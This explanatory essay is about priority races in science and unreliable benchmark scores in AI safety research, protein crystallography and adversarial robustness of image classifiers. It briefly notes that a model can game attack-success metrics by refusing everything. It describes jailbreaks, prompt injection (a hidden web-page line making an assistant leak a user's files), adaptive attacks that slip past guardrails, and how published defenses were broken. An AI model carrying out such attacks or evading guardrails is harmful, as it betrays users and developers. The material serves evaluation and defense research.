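# Racing for the Best Score on AI Safety Benchmarks

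## Benchmarks, attack success rates and credit for being first

AI safety researchers measure much of their progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred harmful requests and a rule for deciding whether a language model complied with each one. A leaderboard ranks models or methods by their scores, on a website or in a paper's results table. Because the items and the rule stay the same, research groups can compare their scores and try to beat each other's. Whoever first reports the lowest rate of harmful answers, or the highest rate of true ones, gets credit. Other researchers have retested some of these record scores, and many did not hold up. It is less clear how much of this comes from competition for credit and how much from the difficulty of measuring safety.

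Most safety benchmarks mainly report a pass–fail rate, which is easy to rank but leaves out how bad the failures were. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. A pass–fail rate was the main or only result in 166 (79%), and just 36 distinguished between levels of harm. In 170 (81%), the designers had fixed in advance which risks to look for, usually with set prompts or templates.

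### Priority and the number in bold

Priority is the credit that goes to the first person or group to publish a result. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of it in a 1957 essay, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists had quarrelled over priority for centuries, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus, and Merton attributed these quarrels to the way science rewards people. Scientists who publish a discovery give it away for anyone to use and keep the recognition for having made it, which goes mostly to whoever was first. Merton did not think vanity explained the quarrels, because modest people quarrelled too, and bystanders with nothing to gain took up the fight on a discoverer's behalf. He thought that so strong a reward would also push some people towards misconduct, although he believed outright fraud was rare. Economists have since measured how priority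 races affect the quality of work in structural biology.

Machine learning researchers often claim priority with a table that lists methods in rows and benchmarks in columns, with the best number in each column in bold. When the bold number is in the row for their own method, they are making a state-of-the-art claim, which means that the method has the best published score on a named benchmark. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched for the phrase "state-of-the-art" in the abstracts of papers at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share containing it frequently exceeded 30%. The practice is clearly common, though some of these mentions may not be claims about the researchers' own method.

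Reviewers seem to expect state-of-the-art results. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes state-of-the-art performance as a key factor in peer review. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study, all three participants who work on natural language processing said that reviewers want a comparison with the current best models. Participants in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy research reported no such pressure. Three people is a very small sample, but the contrast is consistent with the pressure coming from a field's habit of ranking by score, since the privacy researchers' work depends on proofs and formal guarantees.

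A model can have the highest average score on a benchmark without being clearly better than its rivals. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, audio, tabular and time-series tasks. For each pair, Oh tested whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, and whether the ranking would stay the same if a fifth of the datasets were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests. On the leaderboard that Oh examined in most detail, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people make state-of-the-art claims. A model that fails one test may still be the better one, but the results cast doubt on inferring that from its average alone.

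### Attacks, defenses and judges

Unlike most benchmarks, safety benchmarks involve somebody trying to make the system fail. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbade, such as a phishing email. In a *prompt injection*, someone, usually a third party, plants text in material the model reads, hoping to divert it from its user's task. For example, a line hidden in a web page might cause an assistant asked to summarise the page to send its user's private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attack violates, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

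A *defense* is any method meant to stop a model from misbehaving under attack. Examples include extra training on examples of attacks and a *guardrail*, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs.

Whether a defense works depends on who is attacking, so a *threat model* states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. A simple threat model might say, "The attacker sees only the model's replies and may send a thousand messages." Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has everything, including the model's parameters and internal states. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has this access. In the other two settings, the attacker can only send inputs and gets back either the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or just the final text. Nasr and colleagues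 allow the attacker a lot of computing power at all three levels. They reason that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

In a *static evaluation*, testers run a fixed set of attacks, such as the same 200 published jailbreak prompts, against every new defense. An attacker designs or tunes an *adaptive attack* against a particular defense. For example, a tester who knows that a guardrail looks for certain wording searches for wording that it lets through. Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested twelve published defenses in October 2025, object to static tests because they use prompts that worked against earlier models. Blocking those prompts doesn't show that a defense will stop new attacks.

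A *baseline* is the simpler or older method that authors compare a new one against, such as the same model with no defense. The *judge* is the model or program that determines whether an output counts as harmful, refused or true. A typical judge is a second language model that labels each reply "complied" or "refused".

### The attack success rate, on average and at worst

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the usual score for a defense, and lower is better. For a test set of n requests,

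ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

where Jᵢ is 1 if the judge counts the response to request i as a success for the attacker, and 0 if it does not.

Testers who use more than one attack can report either the average ASR or the worst case. Suppose they try three attacks on 100 requests. The attacks succeed on 3, 4 and 5 requests, and no two attacks succeed on the same request. The average ASR is (3% + 4% + 5%) / 3, or 4%. The worst case is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, which is 12% here. For the worst case, Jᵢ in the formula is 1 if any attack succeeds on request i.

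An attacker who can try all three attacks cares about the worst case, 12%. If the testers add a fourth attack that never works, the average falls to 3% while the worst case stays at 12%, so a defense can look better on average because its developers chose weak attacks. Adding attacks can never lower the worst-case figure, but that figure can still be too low because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

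The same gap appears when testers repeat one attack many times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack got one response per request, while the new one got 392. A scoring model picked the best of the 392, and the attack counted as successful if that response passed the judge. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the difference between them does not show which attack is stronger.

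The judge brings in error of its own. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. A reader of the table would conclude that the second system was safer.

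Real judges may do much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked leading judges against human labels and found that they did no better than chance, on average, on the unusual outputs that attacks tend to produce. It also found that some reported gains in attack strength could be due to judge error. It did not test the further changes that particular defenses make to a model's output, which could make judging even harder.

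A model can also reach an ASR of zero by refusing every request, so a low rate means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), most papers on defenses do not fully report this trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests.

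### Choosing the best of twenty

A group can post a record score without having improved anything. Suppose it builds twenty variants of a defense, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same benchmark of 100 requests. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Some variants will therefore score above 10% and others below it by luck.

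If the twenty results are independent and roughly normal, the lowest should be about 1.87 standard errors below the mean, or about 4.4% (10 − 1.87 × 3). The group reports this best variant, so a defense that is no better than the other nineteen appears to have cut the attack success rate by more than half. Its expected rate on a new set of 100 requests is still 10%.

This is *overfitting to the test set*, which means gaining score from features of particular test items that do not carry over to new ones. Nobody in the example cheated, since trying several settings and keeping the best is ordinary engineering. The error is using the same 100 requests both to choose the winner and to report its score. The arithmetic is the same if twenty groups test one defense each and readers remember only the lowest number. In practice, variants of one defense resemble each other, so their results move together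 and the effect is smaller than in the example. However, twenty is not many variants to try, and trying more would make the effect larger.

With a larger test set of 1,000 requests, the standard error drops to about 0.95 points and the best of twenty should show about 8.2%. But most safety test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and they list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for the true rate, but few authors report such an interval.

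Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small prompt sets. A strong automated attack can require hundreds of thousands of passes through the model for a single prompt, which many academic groups cannot afford at scale, and a large enough effect will show up on 50 prompts. That seems right, and it suggests a rough rule for reading results tables: a large benchmark is needed to support a drop from 10% to 5%, but not one from 90% to 5%.

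Overfitting can happen in training as well as in selection. Beyer and colleagues found that a model looks more robust than it is when its developers train it on prompts from the test benchmark or on very similar ones. A model can even overfit to a particular attack. Beyer and colleagues cite R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against one automated attack. The model held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same target phrases but remained vulnerable to one that searches in a different way.

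### Three recurring faults

Later tests of published safety scores have repeatedly found weak baselines, overfitting to the test set, and defenses that fail under *independent re-evaluation* (testing by people who did not propose the method).

A baseline can be weak because nobody put any effort into it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, in which each method had about 50 tries per request but the baseline, which was just the plain request, had one. On one of the safer models, the published success rate was 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best jailbreak. When they also gave the plain requests 50 tries, with settings that made the replies more varied, the baseline rose to 83%. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage disappeared, although the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable because they came from different judges.

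Small choices in the set-up can also distort a baseline. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model under several reasonable configurations and got success rates between 71% and 85%. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered the rate to 47%. Researchers who copy a rival's number from an older paper may therefore be comparing configurations more than methods.

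The same spread matters when other researchers re-test a defense and get worse results. A ten-point difference may come only from using a different template or judge. If the ASR rises from near zero to most of the test set, the defense has a more serious problem, most likely that the original evaluation didn't include the kind of attack that breaks it.

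## Protein structures: a priority race whose effect on quality was measured

Weak baselines and missing attacks could come from haste or from the difficulty of measuring safety. It is hard to tell which when the main evidence of a method's quality is the score its own authors report. Structural biologists have better records. They deposit the three-dimensional protein structures they work out in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which grades how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used those grades to test whether competition for priority lowers the quality of research.

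The worry is an old one. Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

### Why the most important projects are the most rushed

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists independently have the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example in growing a usable protein crystal. More investment raises the chance of success, with diminishing returns. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. More time improves quality, but each extra month adds less than the one before. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started, or when.

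Write P for the project's potential (how much credit a perfect version would bring), m for the time spent on it, and Q(m) for the quality reached, as a share of the best possible. Let π be the chance of finishing first, θ₁ and θ₂ the shares of credit for first and second place, and r the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards. The scientist chooses m to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π θ₁ + (1 − π) θ₂].

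Working longer raises Q(m) but lowers π. The scientist therefore publishes sooner if a rival is more likely to be in the race, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if the reward for first place is much larger than for second.

Suppose a careful version of a project has a quality of 1 and a quick version 0.85. If there is a rival, the careful version loses the race 70% of the time and the quick one 30%. Second place earns half the credit. With a 10% chance of a rival, the careful version is worth about 0.97 and the quick one 0.84, so being careful is the better choice. With a 90% chance, the values are 0.69 and 0.74, so rushing is better.

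The project's potential, P, multiplies the whole expression, so it has no direct effect on the best choice of m. A scientist certain to have no rival would spend as long on an important protein as on an obscure one. But potential does affect the earlier decision about how much to invest. Both scientists invest more in a project with high potential, so each is more likely to face a rival, and both rush. The model therefore predicts that the projects scientists value most will attract the most competition, take the least time and have the lowest quality.

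### What the Protein Data Bank records

Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Extra time can improve both the crystals and the fit.

Hill and Stein combined three measures into a quality index. *Resolution* is the smallest spacing between layers of the crystal that the X-ray data can show. *R-free* measures how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, about 10% of the total, which guards against overfitting much as a fresh test set does. The third measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that the model puts at implausible angles. The archive calculates or independently checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them, and in 2014 it ran the same checks on its older structures.

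The archive also records when scientists took their X-ray data and when they deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein used the time between the two to measure speed. This measure leaves out the months spent growing crystals, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously.

To measure competition, they looked for races in which two teams deposited the same or a very similar protein and the second team did so before the first team's structure became public. The archive keeps each deposit confidential until its paper is published or a year has passed, so a losing team's work becomes public even if the team gives up on its paper.

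Potential was the hardest to measure. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would get in its first three years, using only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its citations exactly either.

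### How much quality fell

The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Among those from ordinary university and company laboratories, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential proteins, which typically took 1.8 years. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

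A loss of that size can matter for drug design. One published rule of thumb is that designing a drug around a protein requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures have a worse resolution than that.

Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts quality well, and the effect of potential shrank by only about 10%. They also compared projects led by the same senior scientist. The gap in quality was about a quarter smaller but still clear, so careless researchers choosing popular topics does not fully explain it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

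Scientists with less reason to race provide a better check. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their structures would fall as steeply with potential as it does for other laboratories, but it fell much less. The two kinds of laboratory produced structures of similar quality for low-potential proteins, but the structural-genomics groups produced better ones for high-potential proteins. The difference between the slopes is 0.4 standard deviations, or a little over half of the original gap, and Hill and Stein attribute it to competition.

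They consider 0.4 conservative because the genomics groups may race a little too. But the comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty increases with potential at the same rate for both kinds of laboratory. The genomics groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins. They could presumably drop a difficult protein more easily than a laboratory that needed a paper from it. If so, some of the 0.4 reflects the choice of proteins.

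Structures that were actually in a race had almost the same quality as the others, which fits less well with the idea that racing lowers quality. The difference was 0.018 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reasonably attribute this to measurement error, since scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and only some of those rivals actually appear. To get around the problem, they used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. An increase of that size was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality.

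This second estimate is valid only if human proteins differ in quality for no reason other than competition. It implies that quality would fall by seven standard deviations if a project went from having no chance of a race to being certain of one. Hill and Stein point out that nothing in their data varies that much. Even so, such a large figure suggests that something besides competition may be affecting the result, and the comparison with the genomics groups seems to be stronger evidence.

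Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects whose details varied at random. Those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a mid-ranking journal. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Their overall score was 3.4% lower, with drops of 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. About a tenth of the people contacted answered, and they were predicting their own behavior. But because the project details varied at random, the difficulty of the protein can't explain the differences.

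### The cost of doing the work twice

Rushing does little harm when other people can add to the work. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But a crystallographer who wants to improve a poor structure usually has to start again with a new crystal.

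Later teams eventually closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and what Hill and Stein estimate the genomics groups would have achieved, measured by the best version of each protein deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this duplicated work by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one. The number ranges from 18,963 to 54,816, depending on what counts as a repeat made to improve quality. At their preferred cost of $120,000 per structure, the total since 1971 is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Using costs from $80,000 to $160,000 widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, they put the Human Genome Project at about $3 billion.

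The top of the range includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the first, so the lower figures are easier to defend. Even those assume that nobody would have repeated the work without a race. The calculation also omits the benefit to other scientists of having the rough structure in the months before a better one was available, which would lower the estimate. Including any drug research delayed by the wait would raise it.

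### What losing a race costs

The model holds only if finishing second is rewarded noticeably less than finishing first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the difference using 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017. In one race, teams at Leiden and at the University of California, Irvine, deposited nearly identical structures a week apart. The Irvine team's structure came out first, and its paper appeared in *Science* and was cited 52 times in five years. The Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and was cited 39 times.

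On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still got 44% of the pair's citations, which is far from winner-take-all. Most of the citation gap came from which journal published the paper, since the gap was only 4% among papers in the same journal. Losing also reduced citations to a scientist's later work by 20%, and by 34% for novices.

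Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them about being scooped, or beaten to publication, after submitting a paper.

| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The archive figures cover only teams that had already finished their structures when a rival beat them, and losing earlier may hurt a team more. However, the survey asked about the same late stage, and Hill and Stein still found scientists too pessimistic when comparing their answers with the most similar races.

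Overestimating the penalty for second place could be enough to cause rushing. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of a rival, the real penalty of 21% makes the careful version worth 0.87 and the quick one 0.80. With the imagined penalty of 59%, the careful version is worth 0.63 and the quick one 0.71, so rushing seems better. These values are based only on citations to the paper and leave out the damage to a career.

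### How haste can spread without anyone choosing it

The scientists in Hill and Stein's model weigh up the odds. An agent-based model, which simulates many individuals following simple rules, can produce a similar result without assuming that they do. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) presents such a model, in which scientists compete to be first to report results and each scientist's strategy is a sample size. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, but it takes longer to collect and gives rivals more time to publish.

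Strategies that bring more reward become more common over the generations. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) used the same kind of selection in an earlier model, in which laboratories that publish more have more "progeny" that inherit their methods. When Tiokhin and colleagues rewarded priority, their population evolved towards smaller samples and the average study became less informative. This did not require any agent to be dishonest or to understand why small samples brought more reward.

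They then tried several changes to the rewards. Increasing the reward for second place, known as *scoop protection*, weakened the effect because agents had less to lose by taking longer.

Lengthening the set-up time for each study also helped. Suppose each observation takes a day. With no set-up time, cutting the sample from 100 to 50 halves the length of a study. With 200 days of set-up, the same cut shortens the study by only a sixth, from 300 days to 250. This is probably also why faster journals are a concern in the model. If scientists have to wait for a decision before moving on, the wait adds a fixed amount of time to every study, and shortening it makes quick, small studies more attractive.

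Large rewards for negative results also led to smaller samples, which complicates the case for reformers who want journals to publish more negative results. This is probably because researchers can easily get a negative result by running a study too small to detect anything.

The model shows that the argument is coherent, but not how large the effect is in a real field. Tiokhin and Derex tested the idea with a laboratory game and reported in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019) that people gathered less information when they had to compete.

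### Remedies, and the case for rewarding priority

Journals such as *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have adopted scoop protection, promising not to hold it against a paper if a similar one came out shortly before. Editors can help reduce the citation penalty, since most of it comes from where the losing paper appears. They also need authors to believe the promise, given how much scientists already overestimate the penalty. Tiokhin warned in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* that such policies are "no panacea" and would not be enough to make research reliable.

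*Preregistration* means recording a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the results, whatever they are. Both make a study more work to start, which helps in the model of Tiokhin and colleagues. A registered report helps more because it secures publication before the slow part of the study begins. Both also make it harder to run many analyses and report only the best.

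Crystallographers once had an informal rule with a similar effect. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone. This rule is close to ideal in Hill and Stein's model, because competition is useful while nobody knows who will be able to start the project but only causes haste once a team has started. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

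None of this justifies abolishing priority, which gives scientists a reason to publish promptly. Competition also draws effort towards problems that many people consider important. Sharing credit more evenly would be difficult too, as the economists Dasgupta and David explained in 1994, because a team that publishes second can't easily prove that it would have reached the same result without reading the first team's paper.

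But a race can also attract too many teams to the same problem and encourage them to keep secrets and cut corners. Hill and Stein decline to say how much competition would be best because they measured only one of its effects, and that seems right. Their results support changes that reduce the penalty for finishing second, but give much less support to slowing research down in general.

### What another field would have to show

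Hill and Stein extended their survey experiment to nine more fields, including cell biology, ecology, optics and social psychology but not computer science, and received 8,237 replies in all. In nearly every field, scientists who expected a rival said they would finish sooner and do fewer checks. A project's potential raised expected competition unusually strongly in structural biology, so quality probably falls less steeply with potential in other fields.

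The explanation depends on conditions that could fail in another field:

- Researchers must largely agree in advance on which problems are important. Crystallographers have something like a map of unsolved proteins, while people opening up a new subject do not.
- Finishing second must be costly, or researchers must believe that it is.
- Extra time must reliably improve the work. If quality depends on a lucky insight, publishing early loses little.
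- Rivals must be unable to follow each other's progress. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. In a field where everyone posts drafts, a team could see that it had no rival and take its time.

If racing for credit explains poor work in a field such as AI safety, researchers should work faster on the most prized problems than on others, and the results should be worse by a measure of quality they do not control. The gap should be smaller among researchers who gain little from being first. It should persist when the same researchers' contested and uncontested projects are compared, and narrow after a change that increases the reward for finishing second.

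*Reliable novelty*, an essay on scientific publishing, argues that the most prestigious journals may publish the least reliable research. Such a link would be much weaker evidence than the protein structure measurements, because it could arise from authors rushing but also from editors preferring surprising results, which are more often wrong.

Both models also describe races to be first with an answer. A crystallographer gets credit mainly for solving the protein, and the quality index is a by-product. Neither model covers a race in which credit goes to whoever reports the best score, where researchers have a direct reason to raise the score itself and could spend a long time doing so.

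## Image classifiers: broken defenses and a leaderboard built to check them

Researchers who defend image classifiers against attacks have competed over scores for more than a decade. An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on attacking and defending these models at over 3,000. Many of the defenses failed when other groups tested them, and some of the testers later set up a leaderboard whose maintainers run the attacks themselves.

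### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a person looking at an altered picture of a cat still sees the same cat, but the classifier labels it "dog".

Researchers have to define "slightly" before they can compare defenses. A computer stores each color value of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the most common rule lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Another rule limits the total size of the change across the picture. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes.

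The score for a defense is its *robust accuracy*, or accuracy under the worst allowed change to the input. For n test pictures,

robust accuracy = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where Rᵢ is 1 if the classifier labels picture i correctly under every allowed change, and 0 if even one change fools it. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is called *clean accuracy*.

Nobody can try every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, each with up to 17 allowed settings, so it can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a harmful change, and they count the pictures on which it finds none. That count is only an upper bound on the number of pictures that are safe from every allowed change, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. We should therefore expect later tests to find lower scores, even if every author was careful and honest.

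### Ten detectors in 2017

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect the altered pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

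One detector was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial pictures made by an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who took it into account succeeded every time and had to change the pictures only about 10% more.

Another detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It caught 60% of the pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They worked out that the attack was optimizing an unsuitable quantity, replaced that quantity, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defense. The detector was still the best of the ten, because an attacker had to change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much, although a person couldn't see the changes.

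Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it, so they had to rebuild those detectors. Their versions may differ somewhat from the originals.

### Why a failed search can look like a strong defense

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker computes the gradient, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search fails even though changes that would fool the classifier still exist.

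If a classifier gives a picture a score of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the usual formula converts these scores to a 95% probability of "cat". Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any picture, so the classifier remains exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "cat" becomes 1 − e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

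In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that a published CIFAR-10 model had a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which made the standard attack ineffective. When they divided the model's output scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this kind of problem throughout the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They tested all nine whose authors claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven depended on what they called *obfuscated gradients*. Some used steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient, while others added randomness or ran very long chains of computation.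 Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, mainly by replacing the awkward steps with smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness. (The authors of one of the six had proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples and said that they did not intend it as a defense.)

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attacker's search has failed:

- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
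- An attack that may change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

One of these signs was already present in a paper whose defense Athalye and colleagues re-tested. The defense converted pixel values into strings of on–off digits, and the paper reported 80% robust accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. It also reported that pictures that fooled a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well, so the 80% figure could not have been right. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to 30%.

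### Why adversarial training held up better

The two defenses that kept their claims in 2018 both used *adversarial training*. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the developer runs an attack on each training picture to find the most harmful allowed change, then adjusts the model to label the altered picture correctly. The attack starts again on the adjusted model, and so on through training. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize

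average over pictures of [max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)],

where x is the picture, y its correct label and the loss measures the model's error.

This method doesn't depend on blocking the attacker's search. Gradient attacks on Madry and colleagues' model worked for some pictures, so their failure on the others is better evidence that those pictures are hard to attack. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks for a failed search that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Their claim was also modest, with robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, far below the figures claimed for some of the broken defenses.

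Adversarial training works poorly when the attack used in it is weak. The defense with on–off digits included adversarial training, but the digits weakened the attack used in training. At 30%, the defense was less robust than adversarial training alone. Training on one kind of change also gives a model only limited protection from others. Even so, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, called adversarial training one of the few reliable methods after a decade of research.

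### Thirteen defenses whose authors had mostly tried adaptive attacks

Researchers tested their defenses better after these results. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no authors tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Authors also shared their code more often. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and got the code for all of them.

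Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model, so the defense had added nothing. In all but one case, the researchers who built the defense agreed that the new attack worked, and in the remaining case they did not reply. The thirteen are not a random sample, since Tramèr's team chose them to illustrate different ideas and left out defenses they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. But the team reported every defense it had chosen, including any that turned out to share a weakness.

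The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because papers about broken defenses usually show only the final attack, not how the researchers found it. Their own paper therefore describes how they developed their attack on each defense, starting from their first reading about it.

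Lack of know-how and the difficulty of the task probably both explain a good deal of this. Incentives may also matter, because researchers who break their own defense lose the result they hoped to publish. None of the three re-evaluations measured competition, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### AutoAttack: the same four attacks for everyone

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out guidelines for testing defenses, but Croce and Hein found that even authors who tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no manual tuning.

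Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step size as they go. One of them uses a measure of error that does not change when a model's scores are multiplied by a constant, which deals with the problem in the cat example. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so it can work even when gradients are useless. The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the earlier ones, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four.

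Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in the papers in all but two cases, and it was more than 10% lower for 13 models, about a quarter of the total. The original authors could not have run the same test because two of AutoAttack's four attacks were new.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard can repair

RobustBench, launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. Its maintainers independently test each submitted model, with fixed limits on how much an attack can change an image. This avoids two common problems in results tables, inconsistent attacks and self-reported scores. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did.

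The maintainers exclude three kinds of model, because standard attacks often fail on them for reasons unrelated to real robustness:

- models whose gradients are zero
- models that behave randomly
- models that solve an optimization problem each time they label a picture

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules could bias the ranking, since even a good defense can't enter if it uses randomness. They kept the leaderboard narrow so that its scores would be reliable.

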